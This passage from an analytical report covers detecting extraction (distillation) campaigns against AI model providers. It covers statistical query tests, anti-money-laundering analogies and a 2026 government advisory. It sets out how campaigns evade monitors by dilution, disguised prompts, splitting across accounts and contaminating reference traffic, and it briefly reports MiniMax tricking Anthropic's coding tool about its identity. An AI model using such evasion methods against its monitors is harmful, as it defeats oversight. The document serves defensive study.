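The researchers tested the method on fourteen pairs, each matching a set of attack queries with a set of ordinary ones. For each pair and each of three random seeds, they built windows of 1,500 queries: 50 windows of ordinary queries, 50 of attack queries, and 50 at each of the extraction shares 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%.

On average, the test flagged 0.3% of innocent windows. It detected 59.0% of windows with an extraction share of 5%, 93.7% at 10%, and all of them at 25% or more. The averages at the lower shares hide large differences between attacks:

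| Attack queries | Ordinary queries | Detected at 5% | Detected at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading-comprehension questions inside a template | The same kind of questions without the template | 100% | 100% |
| Generated medical questions | Medical questions from chatbot users | 47% | 100% |
| Selected Wikipedia text (four pairs) | Film reviews, news or social media posts | 28–100% | 99–100% |
| Random words (four pairs) | Inputs for four language tasks | 65–91% | 100% |
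| Wikipedia text (four pairs) | Inputs for the same four tasks | 4–53% | 51–100% |

The last two rows show that detection depends heavily on the kind of text the attacker sends. When the ordinary queries were yes-or-no questions, the test detected 90.7% of windows containing 5% random words but only 4.0% of those containing 5% Wikipedia text. Nearly all the misses at a 10% share came from two pairs that used Wikipedia text. A real campaign has little reason to send random words to a modern language model, so the harder pairs are probably the better guide to real attacks.

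The false positive rate is lower than the roughly 5% expected from a threshold at the 95th percentile because step 5 averages 20 comparisons. That average varies less than the single comparisons that set the threshold, so innocent windows seldom reach it. With only one comparison in step 5, the false positive rate rose to 5.3%, while detection at a 5% share fell only from 60.9% to 56.4%. Five comparisons worked nearly as well as 20.

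They also adapted six older methods to the same task. All six scored the same windows and took their thresholds from ordinary traffic alone.

| Method | What it measures | False positives | Detected at 5% | Detected at 10% | Detected at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Difference between the two query distributions | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Average distance from the centre of ordinary queries | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% |
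| Pseudo-class energy | Average distance from clusters of ordinary queries | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| DATE | Average strangeness of the text | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% |
| SEAT | Share of very similar pairs | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% |
| CAP | How much of the embedding space the queries cover | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% |
| PRADA | Spacing between nearest queries | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% |

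Mahalanobis distance detected more windows at the 5% share, but it also flagged one in seven innocent windows. The table slightly favors MMD because only MMD averaged 20 comparisons, but even with a single comparison it produced fewer false positives than any of the older methods.

Methods that score each query and average the scores can also miss attacks, because two very different sets of queries can have the same average. Pseudo-class energy missed every window in three of the 14 pairs, even when the windows contained only attack queries. It detected all the attack-only windows in the other eleven pairs.

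### Why dilution weakens the signal

The definition of MMD makes it possible to calculate the effect of dilution. As *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) explains, the kernel gives each distribution $P$ a mean embedding $\mu_P$, which is the average position of its queries in the space that the kernel defines. Squared MMD is the squared distance between two such averages:

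$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \lVert \mu_P - \mu_Q \rVert^2$$

Let $P_b$ be the distribution of ordinary queries, $P_a$ the distribution of extraction queries, and $\rho$ the extraction share. The window's average position is then $(1-\rho)\mu_b + \rho\mu_a$. Subtracting the ordinary average $\mu_b$ leaves $\rho(\mu_a - \mu_b)$, so the squared MMD between the window and ordinary traffic is

$$\rho^2 \, \mathrm{MMD}^2(P_b, P_a)$$

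When extraction makes up 5% of the traffic, $\rho^2$ is 0.0025, so 1/400 of the signal remains. If a window of pure extraction had a squared MMD of 0.06, a window with 5% extraction would have a squared MMD of 0.00015.

The provider can compensate with larger windows. The chance difference between two innocent batches of $n$ queries shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, so the strength of the signal compared with chance is proportional to $n\rho^2$. The researchers varied the window size on five of the fourteen pairs, and detection increased with this quantity:

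| Queries in the window | Extraction share | $n\rho^2$ | Windows detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.25 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 10% | 1 | 4.8% |
| 1,500 | 5% | 3.75 | 74.4% |
| 1,500 | 10% | 15 | 93.6% |

A window of 100 queries at a 5% share contains five extraction queries, and the test almost never detects them. The 74.4% for the larger window is higher than the 59.0% in the main results because the five pairs were easier on average. If the formula still held at smaller shares, a provider would need about 37,500 queries for the same chance of detection at a 1% share, and about 3.75 million at 0.1%.

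A larger window helps only if the extraction share stays about the same. Suppose 75 of every 1,500 requests through a relay are extraction requests, a share of 5%. If the provider combines ten such windows from that relay, $n\rho^2$ rises from 3.75 to 37.5. If it instead adds 13,500 requests from unrelated customers to the first window, the share falls to 0.5% and $n\rho^2$ falls to 0.375. The provider should therefore collect traffic over a longer period from accounts it has already linked, rather than add traffic from elsewhere.

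A lower threshold also catches more of the diluted campaigns. On the same five pairs, lowering it from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised detection at a 5% share from 74.4% to 83.6% and false positives from 0.0% to 1.6%.

A better kernel can also help, and *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016) describes how to choose the one that gives the test the best chance of detecting a difference. The method needs samples from both distributions, and the samples used to choose the kernel must be separate from those used for the test. A provider could choose the kernel using queries from a campaign it had already confirmed, though the resulting test might be worse at recognising a different campaign.

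### When the reference traffic contains extraction

The procedure assumes that the reference traffic is innocent. A provider that has served an undetected campaign for months may have the campaign's queries in its reference set. If they make up a fraction $c$ of that set, the reference's average position moves towards the extraction queries as well, and the signal becomes

$$(\rho - c)^2 \, \mathrm{MMD}^2(P_b, P_a)$$

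The test then measures how far the window's extraction share is from the reference's share. Liu, Guo and Dong added attack queries to the reference set and measured the effect, using one random seed:

| Extraction in the reference set | False positives | Detected at 5% | Detected at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

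These results closely match the formula. When 5% of the reference set is extraction traffic, a window that also contains 5% looks normal. A clean window differs from that reference by five percentage points, and the test flags it 62.7% of the time, about as often as it flags a window with 5% extraction against a clean reference.

A provider that saw a false positive rate of 62.7% would at least know something was wrong. But if a campaign runs steadily through all of a relay's traffic, there are no clean windows to cause false alarms, and the test raises no alarms. Contamination of 1% is also hard to notice, because it halved detection at the 5% share without changing the false positive rate.

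Reference sets are most at risk when the provider updates them automatically. Khilar simulated campaigns that grew gradually while the detector was learning what was normal. The gradual growth reduced the detection rate of the study's most robust detector from 98% to 32%, and that of two others almost to zero. In an earlier experiment with a different detector, comparing traffic with a fixed set from the first weeks raised detection from 12% to 44%, but false alarms reached 5.2% as ordinary use drifted from the old data. Khilar advises providers to keep fixed copies of the reference data as well as updated ones, and to check how the thresholds change.

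### Choosing the reference group

Even a clean reference set can cause false alarms if it doesn't match the reseller's legitimate traffic. The customers of a reseller that specialises in coding tools will send far more programming requests than the provider's average customer. Suppose the extra programming requests make up 20% of the reseller's traffic, and that programming requests are as far from the provider's average as extraction requests are. Squaring the shares gives 0.04 for the extra programming requests and 0.0025 for a 5% extraction stream. The first figure is 16 times larger, so the test would flag every window from this reseller whether or not it contained extraction.

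The false positive rate of 0.3% doesn't account for this problem. In each of the fourteen pairs, the innocent windows came from the same dataset as the reference traffic, so the reference group always matched them.

A provider could instead compare an intermediary's current traffic with its past traffic. This removes stable differences between intermediaries, such as a preference for programming, but an innocent change could still raise an alarm, for instance if a reseller has just signed a large law firm. The past traffic may also already contain the extraction campaign, especially if the intermediary itself is the extractor. Many transfer stations have little usable history because they keep replacing their accounts.

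The provider can also compare the intermediary with others that have similar customers. This can reveal even a campaign that has been running for as long as the provider has records, unless the other intermediaries are carrying it too. Since a campaign may use several resellers, the provider should leave one intermediary out of the reference group at a time and see whether the result changes.

It would be sensible to compare a relay both with its own past and with similar relays. One that matches its own past but differs from similar relays may have carried a steady extraction campaign all along, or it may just have unusual customers. To find out which, the provider would have to read a sample of the requests, if its contracts allow this.

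When an alarm proves false, Pal and colleagues suggest adding that customer's queries to the detector's training data so that it stops raising the same alarm. This is reasonable for a customer whose identity the provider has checked. But if the provider wrongly dismissed an alarm about an anonymous relay, adding the relay's queries would train the detector to treat extraction as normal.

### Results on real chatbot traffic

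Larger windows reduce chance differences but not real changes in demand from week to week. Khilar reran the MMD test on 24 weeks of the chatbot logs described earlier, using thresholds based on whole past weeks. The thresholds should have produced false alarms in 1% of innocent weeks but produced them in 11.6%. The test detected a simulated campaign of maths problems in 60% of weeks, one of programming problems in 32%, and one that used a broad mixture of instructions in only 1%. Conditions were fairly favourable to the detector, because campaign accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts in each window. Khilar counted a detection only if the alarm disappeared when the campaign was removed, a somewhat stricter criterion than the June study's.

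The two studies' results probably differ partly because they sampled ordinary traffic differently. Random batches from one dataset differ only by chance, while one week of real conversations also differs from another in its users and topics. The result on real traffic better indicates what a provider should expect, although it comes from one public log of English consumer chat.

MMD also doesn't use information about which account sent each request. Khilar's most robust detector uses it to look for accounts with similar unusual topics, as in the clustering method described earlier. Khilar fixed the detector's design, then ran it once on 17 later weeks. It detected the maths campaign in every week, with false alarm rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. When the campaign accounts also sent many ordinary prompts, it still detected the campaign in 50% to 96% of weeks, depending on the set-up.

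Neither approach can yet reliably detect a very small campaign in a very large population. Khilar found no detector that had both a usable false alarm rate and a reasonable detection rate when campaign accounts made up 2.5% or less of all accounts. A campaign with 50 of 100,000 accounts would make up 0.05%. The provider therefore still has to link accounts first to narrow the search.

The June study used no production traffic and did not cover tool use, multi-turn conversations or a broad range of languages. Coding agents are likely to cause particular trouble. 1,500 of their requests might come from only 30 sessions and repeat much of the same text, which would make chance differences much larger than the calculation above assumes. Many of the requests would also begin with the same long instructions from the coding tool, so an encoder that processes only the beginning of a text would capture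 little else.

### Campaigns that resemble ordinary use

An extractor can choose queries that look more like ordinary ones. Liu, Guo and Dong tested two ways of doing this with a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. When extraction queries made up 5% of the traffic, one method cut the detection rate from 84% to 70% and the other cut it to 78%. At shares of 10% or more, detection stayed at 100%. Both methods also lowered the student's accuracy from 76% to 67%. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the student lost roughly a third of its advantage over guessing.

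Khilar found a larger loss from disguise. Every simulated campaign that escaped all the detectors gave a small student model at most 42% of the improvement in maths that an easily detected campaign gave. This loss appeared only in a student that lacked the skill to begin with. Another small model, which already knew some maths, gained 9.8 points from 100 examples, and disguised prompts worked as well as obvious ones. The laboratories that providers accuse of extraction start with strong models of their own, so they may lose less from disguise than either experiment suggests.

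Extraction queries are even harder to detect when they are prompts from real users. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which shares two of the June study's three researchers, retested MMD on attack batches of 50 queries with no innocent traffic mixed in. MMD flagged all 20 batches from an attack that generated its own templates and follow-up questions, but none of the 20 from an attack that drew on a fixed pool, in which 80% of the queries were real chatbot prompts. The test was small, with only four innocent batches to check for false positives. However, the small batches are unlikely to be the main reason for the misses, because MMD caught every batch of the same size from the other attack.

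Any test of queries also has a mathematical limit. Khilar considers a campaign whose requests follow exactly the same distribution as those of some group of innocent accounts. If such a group appears in a fraction $\pi$ of weeks, a test with a false positive rate of at most $\alpha$ can detect the campaign in at most $\alpha/\pi$ of weeks. With a false positive rate of 1% and an innocent group that appears in 20% of weeks, the limit is 5%, even with better embeddings or larger windows.

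If the campaign differs even slightly from ordinary use, the provider can accumulate evidence from week to week. The best possible test then needs an average of about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

weeks, where $D$ measures how much evidence a typical week provides. For $\alpha = 1\%$, the numerator is about 4.6, so a campaign with a $D$ of 0.5 would take about nine weeks to detect and one with a $D$ of 0.1 about 46. Meanwhile, the extractor keeps collecting answers. In one of Khilar's experiments, a test that limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1% took three weeks to catch an obvious maths campaign. By then the student had gained 12.7 points, compared with 15.9 after 10,000 examples.

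Khilar also calculates how much an extractor could collect unnoticed by an ideal monitor that already knew which accounts to watch. The number of useful requests the extractor could add beyond the ordinary rate grows only with the square root of the campaign's total volume. In the chat logs, about 1.5% of ordinary requests concerned the maths that the extractor wanted. A campaign that sent 1,640 requests a week for twelve weeks could include only about 51 more of these than the same number of ordinary requests would. A real monitor doesn't know which accounts to watch, so the practical limit would be higher.

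*Model Privacy* (2025), a theoretical paper, assumes the hardest case for detection, in which attackers and ordinary users draw their queries from the same distribution. Comparing query distributions then cannot distinguish the two groups, and the paper instead studies defences that alter the model's answers.

A company that replays its own users' requests, as Xiaomi did, comes close to meeting this assumption. Its requests may still stand out if it forwards only the most useful ones, because that changes the mix. For example, DeepSeek's preference for users of outside coding tools would have made its relayed traffic look unusual compared with all of Claude's traffic, though the same requests might have looked ordinary among those of Claude's other coding customers.

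## Tracing layered money, and what carries over to queries

Query tests work poorly when a campaign is small or forwards real users' requests. Banks have a similar problem, since a single transfer in a laundering scheme usually looks like any other. They therefore also examine the money's route, including who sent it, how quickly it moved on and where it ended up. Some of their methods would help a provider trace requests through several resellers, but others rely on features of money that queries don't share.

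### How banks follow layered funds

The simplest monitoring systems apply fixed rules to each account. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so launderers split larger sums into deposits below that amount, which is called structuring or smurfing. A bank can add up an account's cash deposits over several days and flag the account if the total passes $10,000.

It can also measure how close the deposits are to the limit. *Project Aurora* (2023), a test of money-laundering detectors by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, used the sum of squared distances to reporting thresholds as one of its signals. Deposits of $9,900, $9,800 and $9,700 are $100, $200 and $300 below the limit, so the squared distances add up to 140,000. For three deposits of $2,000, they add up to 192 million. A low sum is suspicious, but a shop that takes in just under $10,000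 on a typical day would also have one.

An extractor can stay under a limit on exchanges in the same way, by splitting its requests among accounts.

Banks also draw payments as a graph, with accounts as points and payments as arrows. In a fan-out, one account pays many others. In a fan-in, many accounts pay one. In a cycle, the money passes through other accounts and returns to the first. If a launderer sends $9,500 to each of ten accounts and all ten pay the same company two days later, each account has only one unremarkable transfer in and another out. The graph shows a fan-out followed by a fan-in, through accounts that keep almost none of the money.

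These shapes all have innocent versions. A payroll is a fan-out, a landlord's rents are a fan-in, and a refund is a short cycle. Banks therefore also consider the speed and size of the payments and what they know about the customers.

Bitcoin investigators can see every transaction on a public ledger, but the ledger identifies the parties only by addresses, and one person can have thousands. Investigators group addresses by looking for transactions that spend from several at once, since the spender needs a private key for each. If one transaction spends from addresses A and B and another from B and C, all three probably have the same owner. *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (Weber, Weidele and colleagues, 2019) notes an exception for mixers, services that combine several people's coins in one transaction. Outside mixers, the shared use of private keys is much stronger evidence of common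 ownership than the cards, networks and timing that link API accounts.

Launderers have adapted to this tracing. The law article *Crypto Money Laundering* (Jiang, 2026) lists mixers, "chain hopping" from one blockchain to another, and nested services, which operate through accounts at a larger exchange. All three resemble ways of hiding an end customer from an AI provider. A transfer station pools many customers' requests, extractors switch between access routes, and resellers buy from other resellers. The main difference is that mixers obscure information that anyone could otherwise read on a public blockchain (U.S. Treasury, *Innovative Technologies to Counter Illicit Finance Involving Digital Assets*, 2026), while requests to an AI model leave no public record.

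Estimates of how much blockchain activity is illicit vary widely, even though the ledger is public. Jiang contrasts Chainalysis's estimate that less than 1% of transactions are illicit with an academic estimate of 23%. The academic study covers Bitcoin's early years, up to 2017, which probably explains some of the gap. If experts can disagree this much about public records, we shouldn't expect a precise figure for how much relayed AI traffic is extraction.

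### Detectors trained on known cases

Fixed rules find only the patterns that someone wrote down. A learned detector is trained on past transactions that investigators have labelled as illicit or lawful. The best-known public test is the Elliptic dataset, which Weber and colleagues released in 2019 with Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency. It contains 203,769 Bitcoin transactions and 234,355 flows of money between them. Investigators labelled 2% of the transactions as illicit, because they came from sources such as scams and ransomware operators, and 21% as lawful. The other 77% have no label.

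Each transaction comes with 166 numbers, such as its fee and the amount it moved, that describe it and its immediate neighbours. The data cover 49 periods about two weeks apart. The researchers trained their detectors on the first 34 periods and tested them on the last 15.

One of the detectors was a graph convolutional network, which learns from a transaction's neighbours as well as from the transaction itself. Each layer of the network computes

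$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\hat{A} H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right)$$

where $H^{(l)}$ contains a list of numbers for every transaction, $\hat{A}$ mixes each transaction's numbers with those of its neighbours, and $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights learned in training. The function $\sigma$ usually replaces negative results with zero. After two layers, each transaction's numbers depend on transactions up to two steps away.

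| Detector | Flagged transactions that were illicit | Illicit transactions that it flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40.4% | 59.3% | 0.481 |
| Graph network | 81.2% | 51.2% | 0.628 |
| Random forest | 95.6% | 67.0% | 0.788 |
| Random forest with the graph network's output | 97.1% | 67.5% | 0.796 |

The first column of percentages is the precision $P$, and the second is the detection rate, or recall, $R$. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, so both must be high for a detector to score well. The random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, clearly beat the graph network. Adding the graph network's output improved the random forest only slightly.

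Recent work suggests that these scores are too high. They look excellent for a field in which, according to Weber and colleagues, false positive rates above 90% are standard. That figure presumably means the share of alerts that flag innocent customers, since a bank couldn't operate if it flagged 90% of its innocent customers.

The trouble is clearest in Elliptic++, a later version of the data. *Demystifying Fraudulent Transactions and Illicit Nodes in the Bitcoin Network* (Elmougy and Liu, 2023) extends the dataset to 822,942 Bitcoin addresses and reports that a random forest reached an F1 of about 0.85 on the illicit ones. *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen, 2026) repeated the test and found that information from the future had leaked into it. The training and test data were not split in time order, and the numbers describing each address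 summarised its whole history. An address first seen in January 2016 might be described by its total number of transactions up to October 2017, which no detector could have known when the address first appeared.

The researchers matched the dataset to the public ledger and worked out how its creators had calculated each number. They then recalculated every number using only events up to the time of the prediction, and split the data by date. The random forest's F1 fell from 0.846 to 0.291, and it no longer beat logistic regression.

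The original dataset has a milder form of the same problem. It splits the data by date, but Liang and colleagues describe an audit that found information from the test period in many of its features. The audit also found that transactions involving the same address have identical values for some of these features, so a detector could score well by recognising addresses from its training data. In another study they describe, graph features calculated without future information were almost useless on their own and added nothing to the original features.

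A provider could easily make this mistake when testing a detector on past campaigns. An account that sent 40,000 requests in nine days and then stopped probably stopped because the provider banned it, so its lifetime total partly reveals the answer. The provider should calculate every signal as it stood on the day of the test. It should also keep all of one operator's accounts together in either the training data or the test data, or the detector may only learn to recognise that operator.

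Real data also have incomplete labels, because many laundering transactions are never found. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (2023), by researchers at IBM and elsewhere, argues that simulated data can therefore be better for comparing detectors. The researchers built AMLworld, which simulates payments between people and companies and is calibrated to resemble real transactions. Every laundering payment in it is correctly labeled. *AMLgentex* (2025) explains that AMLworld represents the relationships between people and companies as a circular flow of money and models the stages of laundering explicitly.

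The disadvantage is that simulated launderers do only what their programmers thought of. A bank can therefore use AMLworld scores to choose between two detectors, but not to predict how many real launderers either one will catch. Khilar's method of adding simulated campaigns to real chatbot logs is a reasonable compromise for AI providers. The added campaigns have perfect labels and the background is real, though the real logs may contain undetected extraction.

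Money laundering researchers are also changing what their detectors classify. *The Shape of Money Laundering* (2024), by the team behind Elliptic, labels groups of connected transactions instead of single ones. This fits the problem better, for much the same reason that a provider learns more from a pool of accounts than from one request.

### Which of the mixed dollars are illicit?

Tracing becomes harder when illicit and clean money are mixed in one account, because the dollars in a bank balance can't be told apart. If an account holds $300 of illicit money and $700 of clean money and then pays out $400, courts and investigators need a rule to decide how much of the $400 is illicit.

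| Rule | Illicit part of the $400 paid out | Illicit part of the $600 left |
|---|---|---|
| Poison | $400 | $600 |
| Proportional | $120 | $180 |
| First in, first out, if the illicit money arrived first | $300 | $0 |
| First in, first out, if the clean money arrived first | $0 | $300 |

Under the poison rule, any contact with illicit money taints the whole account, so the $300 of illicit money immediately taints all $1,000. If the recipient of the $400 already had $600 of clean money, that account becomes fully tainted too. No illicit money goes untracked, but after enough payments nearly every account would be tainted.

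The proportional rule treats 30% of every payment as illicit, because 30% of the balance was illicit. The illicit total stays at $300 but is spread across more accounts. The same recipient would hold $1,000, of which $120, or 12%, is illicit. After many more payments, a large number of accounts would each have a small illicit share, and someone would have to decide what share is too small to matter.

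First-in-first-out treats the account as a queue. English courts have applied it to bank accounts since Clayton's Case in 1816. The rule keeps the total at $300 and concentrates it among a few recipients, which makes the money easier to pursue. But the result depends entirely on the order of the deposits, and in this example it is either $300 or nothing.

None of these rules is a good way to sort requests from a reseller's account. Courts need a rule for dollars because one dollar is the same as another, but requests differ. Suppose an account has sent 1,000 requests, 300 of them from an extraction campaign, and the provider wants to know how many of Tuesday's 400 requests were part of the campaign. If the provider has stored the text, it can examine Tuesday's requests and group them by customer.

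If it hasn't stored the text but has a good estimate of the overall share, perhaps from the intermediary's records, the proportional rule gives a sensible guess of 120. If the campaign's requests were scattered at random, the 95% range would be about 106 to 134. But campaigns often run in bursts, in which case Tuesday's traffic could contain anywhere from none of the campaign's requests to all 300.

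First-in-first-out doesn't apply here, because a relay normally forwards each request immediately and does not build up a balance. The poison rule would treat every customer as an extractor, wrongly equating resale with extraction.

The poison rule fits better once the answers come back. If the reseller saves the 300 answers and sells them to two laboratories, each laboratory has all 300, and so does the reseller. The proportional rule and first-in-first-out both assume that paying out money leaves less behind, but selling copies doesn't reduce what the reseller holds. The poison rule's growing total, which is an error for money, here reflects a real increase in copies. Still, calling a whole dataset extracted because it contains a few of Claude's answers would be misleading, since how much those answers could teach a student model depends on their number and quality.

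### Where queries differ from money

Because answers can be copied, finding them doesn't undo the harm. A court can freeze the laundered money it finds, which keeps it from the launderer, but a provider that finds its answers in a laboratory's files can't know how many other copies exist. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, while purchases of other people's conversations remain hard to prevent. These purchases may also happen months after the original request, when the account that sent it no longer exists.

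The text of a request gives the provider some evidence of its purpose, as when a customer asks the model to solve a programming problem and write out all its reasoning. A bank often can't tell from a payment record whether $9,500 was for a car or for drugs. The text is also usually more distinctive than a payment amount. Thousands of people may transfer exactly $500 on the same day, but two unrelated customers are very unlikely to send the same 2,000-word prompt unless their software wrote most of it.

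This would make requests easier to trace than money if each intermediary kept compatible records, but no ledger links one API hop to the next. An international standard called the travel rule requires banks to send details of the payer and the recipient with a transfer, whereas an API request normally carries only the key for the current hop.

A provider and a cooperative aggregator could fill the gap by both storing a fingerprint of each request, computed with a secret key that only they share. If the provider flagged 500 requests, the aggregator could look up their fingerprints to find which customers had sent them. Neither firm would need to keep the text to do this. The aggregator would have to fingerprint the exact version it forwards, because any instruction it added would change the fingerprint. With several intermediaries, each would have to do the same for the requests it forwards,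 and tracing would stop at the first one that refused.

Investigators can also lose track of money when it passes through a firm that won't cooperate. The U.S. Treasury describes cryptocurrency businesses that register in one country, employ staff in a second, keep their data in a third and serve customers in several more. Investigators can still follow coins on the public ledger after they leave such a business, but may not know which customer they belonged to. An AI provider has no such public record, so it may never be able to trace queries past a transfer station that keeps no logs.

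The graph patterns carry over only partly. An extraction campaign fans out from the end customer to a pool of accounts, and the answers fan back in to a single dataset, but the provider sees only the accounts in the middle. The links in a bank's graph are actual payments, whereas a provider has to guess which accounts share an operator. A graph detector trained on those guesses would also learn the mistakes in them.

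Cycles, in which a model's output is sent back to it, are easier to detect because both the output and its return pass through the provider's servers. This happened when Zhipu sent Claude's captured reasoning back to Claude to be cleaned up. Users often paste a model's answer into a new conversation, so a single return is weak evidence, but hundreds of thousands in ten days are hard to explain as ordinary use.

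### What banks gained by pooling their data

A launderer who uses five banks shows each of them only part of the scheme. BIS designed Project Aurora to measure what a wider view would add. Its researchers simulated payments within and between countries, hid laundering schemes among them, and tested several detectors on the payments of a single institution, a whole country, and all the countries together. The simulation included six countries, 29 financial institutions and more than 155,000 accounts, according to BIS's *Project Aurora Phase 2*.

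With data from a single institution, fixed rules caught at most 25% of the launderers, and the learned detectors caught more than twice as many. A graph network with cross-border data caught about 80%. The web page for BIS's *Project Aurora* summarises this as up to three times more laundering detected, but that comparison changes both the detection method and the data. Going from 25% to more than 50% apparently required only better software inside each bank, and the rest of the improvement came with the shared data.

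Sharing seems to have helped more with false alarms. Compared with rules in a single institution, most of the learned detectors cut false positives by about 40% with one institution's data and about 75% with a whole country's. If a bank's own rules led it to investigate 1,000 innocent customers, it would investigate about 600 using a detector with only its own data, and about 250 using one with the country's data.

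Real banks would probably gain less. The researchers assumed that laundering patterns stay the same over time, but real launderers change their methods when banks catch them. *AMLgentex* adds that BIS did not disclose how it generated the data, which makes the result hard to check. Graph features also performed poorly on Elliptic once researchers removed future information, which is another reason for caution.

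A second BIS experiment, *Project Hertha*, found a smaller benefit. It tested whether the operator of a payment system, which sees transfers between many banks but knows little about the customers, could help those banks detect illicit accounts. In simulated data, the operator alone found 39% of illicit accounts and the banks alone found 44%, according to BIS. With the operator's findings, the banks found 12% more illicit accounts than they had alone, which would bring their share to about 49%. For types of crime that the detectors had not seen before, the improvement was 26%.

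An aggregator or cloud platform resembles the payment operator because it may carry one customer's requests to several AI providers. Hertha suggests that information from such an intermediary would usefully supplement a provider's own monitoring, especially against new methods, but would not replace it. The project also found that detectors trained on confirmed cases did far better than those trained without them, so a provider with few confirmed campaigns might gain a lot from another provider's examples.

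Banks already share some information outside such experiments. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets US financial institutions tell one another about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing. Taking part is voluntary, but an institution must first register with the Treasury's financial crimes office and check that the recipient has registered too. It may use what it learns only for limited purposes. The law protects institutions that follow these rules from being sued for sharing.

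Singapore's version is more structured. In April 2024, its central bank opened COSMIC, a platform on which six large banks can exchange information about customers who show several warning signs. It first covered three risks: the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation. A bank can ask another about a customer, volunteer information, or place a customer on a shared watch list when the warning signs are strong enough. The banks share details only about customers whose warning signs meet set thresholds.

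COSMIC and section 314(b) are most useful as examples of the conditions under which competitors can lawfully discuss a customer. Because they are working legal arrangements rather than controlled experiments, we can't tell from them how many more launderers banks catch by sharing information.

### The advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI called for something similar among AI companies. In their advisory, they accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies also claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knows about it.

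The agencies give more detail about targets than about evidence. They say, for example, that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into believing it was a MiniMax product. They cite the scale of a campaign as proof that distillation is central, but scale only shows how much material a company collected, not how much its models depend on it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies also present the government's awareness as an inference and give no direct evidence of state direction.

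Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, didn't come out until August and September 2025, and DeepSeek had released the original R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have had later versions of R1 and V3 in mind. The advisory also includes gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, though OpenAI had published that model's weights under a licence that lets anyone download and use it. These problems don't refute the main accusation, which matches separate reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory alone for any particular claim.

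The NSA, CISA and FBI make three recommendations to American AI companies:

1. Detect unusual prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour.
2. Subtly alter the answers sent to suspected extractors, so that the answers are worth less as training data.
3. Share intelligence among providers, cloud platforms and aggregators, to reveal campaigns that no single firm can see.

They suggest watching for accounts with far more usage than expected for their subscription, new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately, and accounts that send as much traffic as a large company. SecureWorld reports further signs from the advisory, including similar registration and payment details across accounts, frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic.

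The three usage signals resemble a bank's fixed rules and have the same weakness. They would work against a few heavily used accounts, such as subscriptions that a team of developers shares, but probably none would have flagged Moonshot's relay accounts, which averaged fewer than six requests a day. They could also easily flag a start-up whose popular new product takes it from no usage to the maximum on its first day.

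The case for sharing intelligence is stronger. If a campaign sends 6,000 related exchanges in a month to each of three providers, each provider stays below a review limit of 10,000, even though together they have received 18,000. Zhipu's collection of hacking solutions is a real example of a divided campaign, since one company saw the solving and Anthropic mostly saw the grading.

### What AI companies already share

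Competing laboratories have a partial mechanism for this kind of sharing, although SecureWorld says they have no established one. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation attacks. Lawfare reports that Google's example involved 100,000 queries to Gemini. By April the three companies were exchanging information about such attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, according to people familiar with the arrangement cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

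The arrangement builds on a voluntary agreement that the Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025. The Forum's *Progress Update* lists three subjects that members can discuss: weaknesses in their models, threats, and dangerous capabilities. Information about threats can include suspected attackers, their methods, and technical indicators. The Forum says members have shared information of all three kinds, but it doesn't say how much, or whether any of it exposed an extraction campaign.

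The Forum's agreement covers its member firms, and in early 2026 the Forum was only planning to try sharing with outsiders, starting with other frontier AI companies. The advisory goes further and calls for aggregators to take part. They may be the hardest group to include, since the customers under discussion are theirs and losing any of them costs them money.

### Privacy and competition law

Sharing prompts intrudes on privacy much more than sharing payment records, because a prompt may contain a patient's history, a company's source code or a private confession. European data protection law requires a firm to have a legal basis for sharing personal data and to share no more than necessary. A provider with a zero data retention contract may have no text to share. Most of the information that would help another provider is less sensitive, such as card fingerprints, network addresses and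 the fixed template that a campaign attaches to its requests.

If two providers disguise phone numbers with ordinary hashes before exchanging them, either can hash every possible number and work out which ones the other holds. Private set intersection is safer because it lets two firms learn only which entries their lists share. BIS calls it promising but did not test it.

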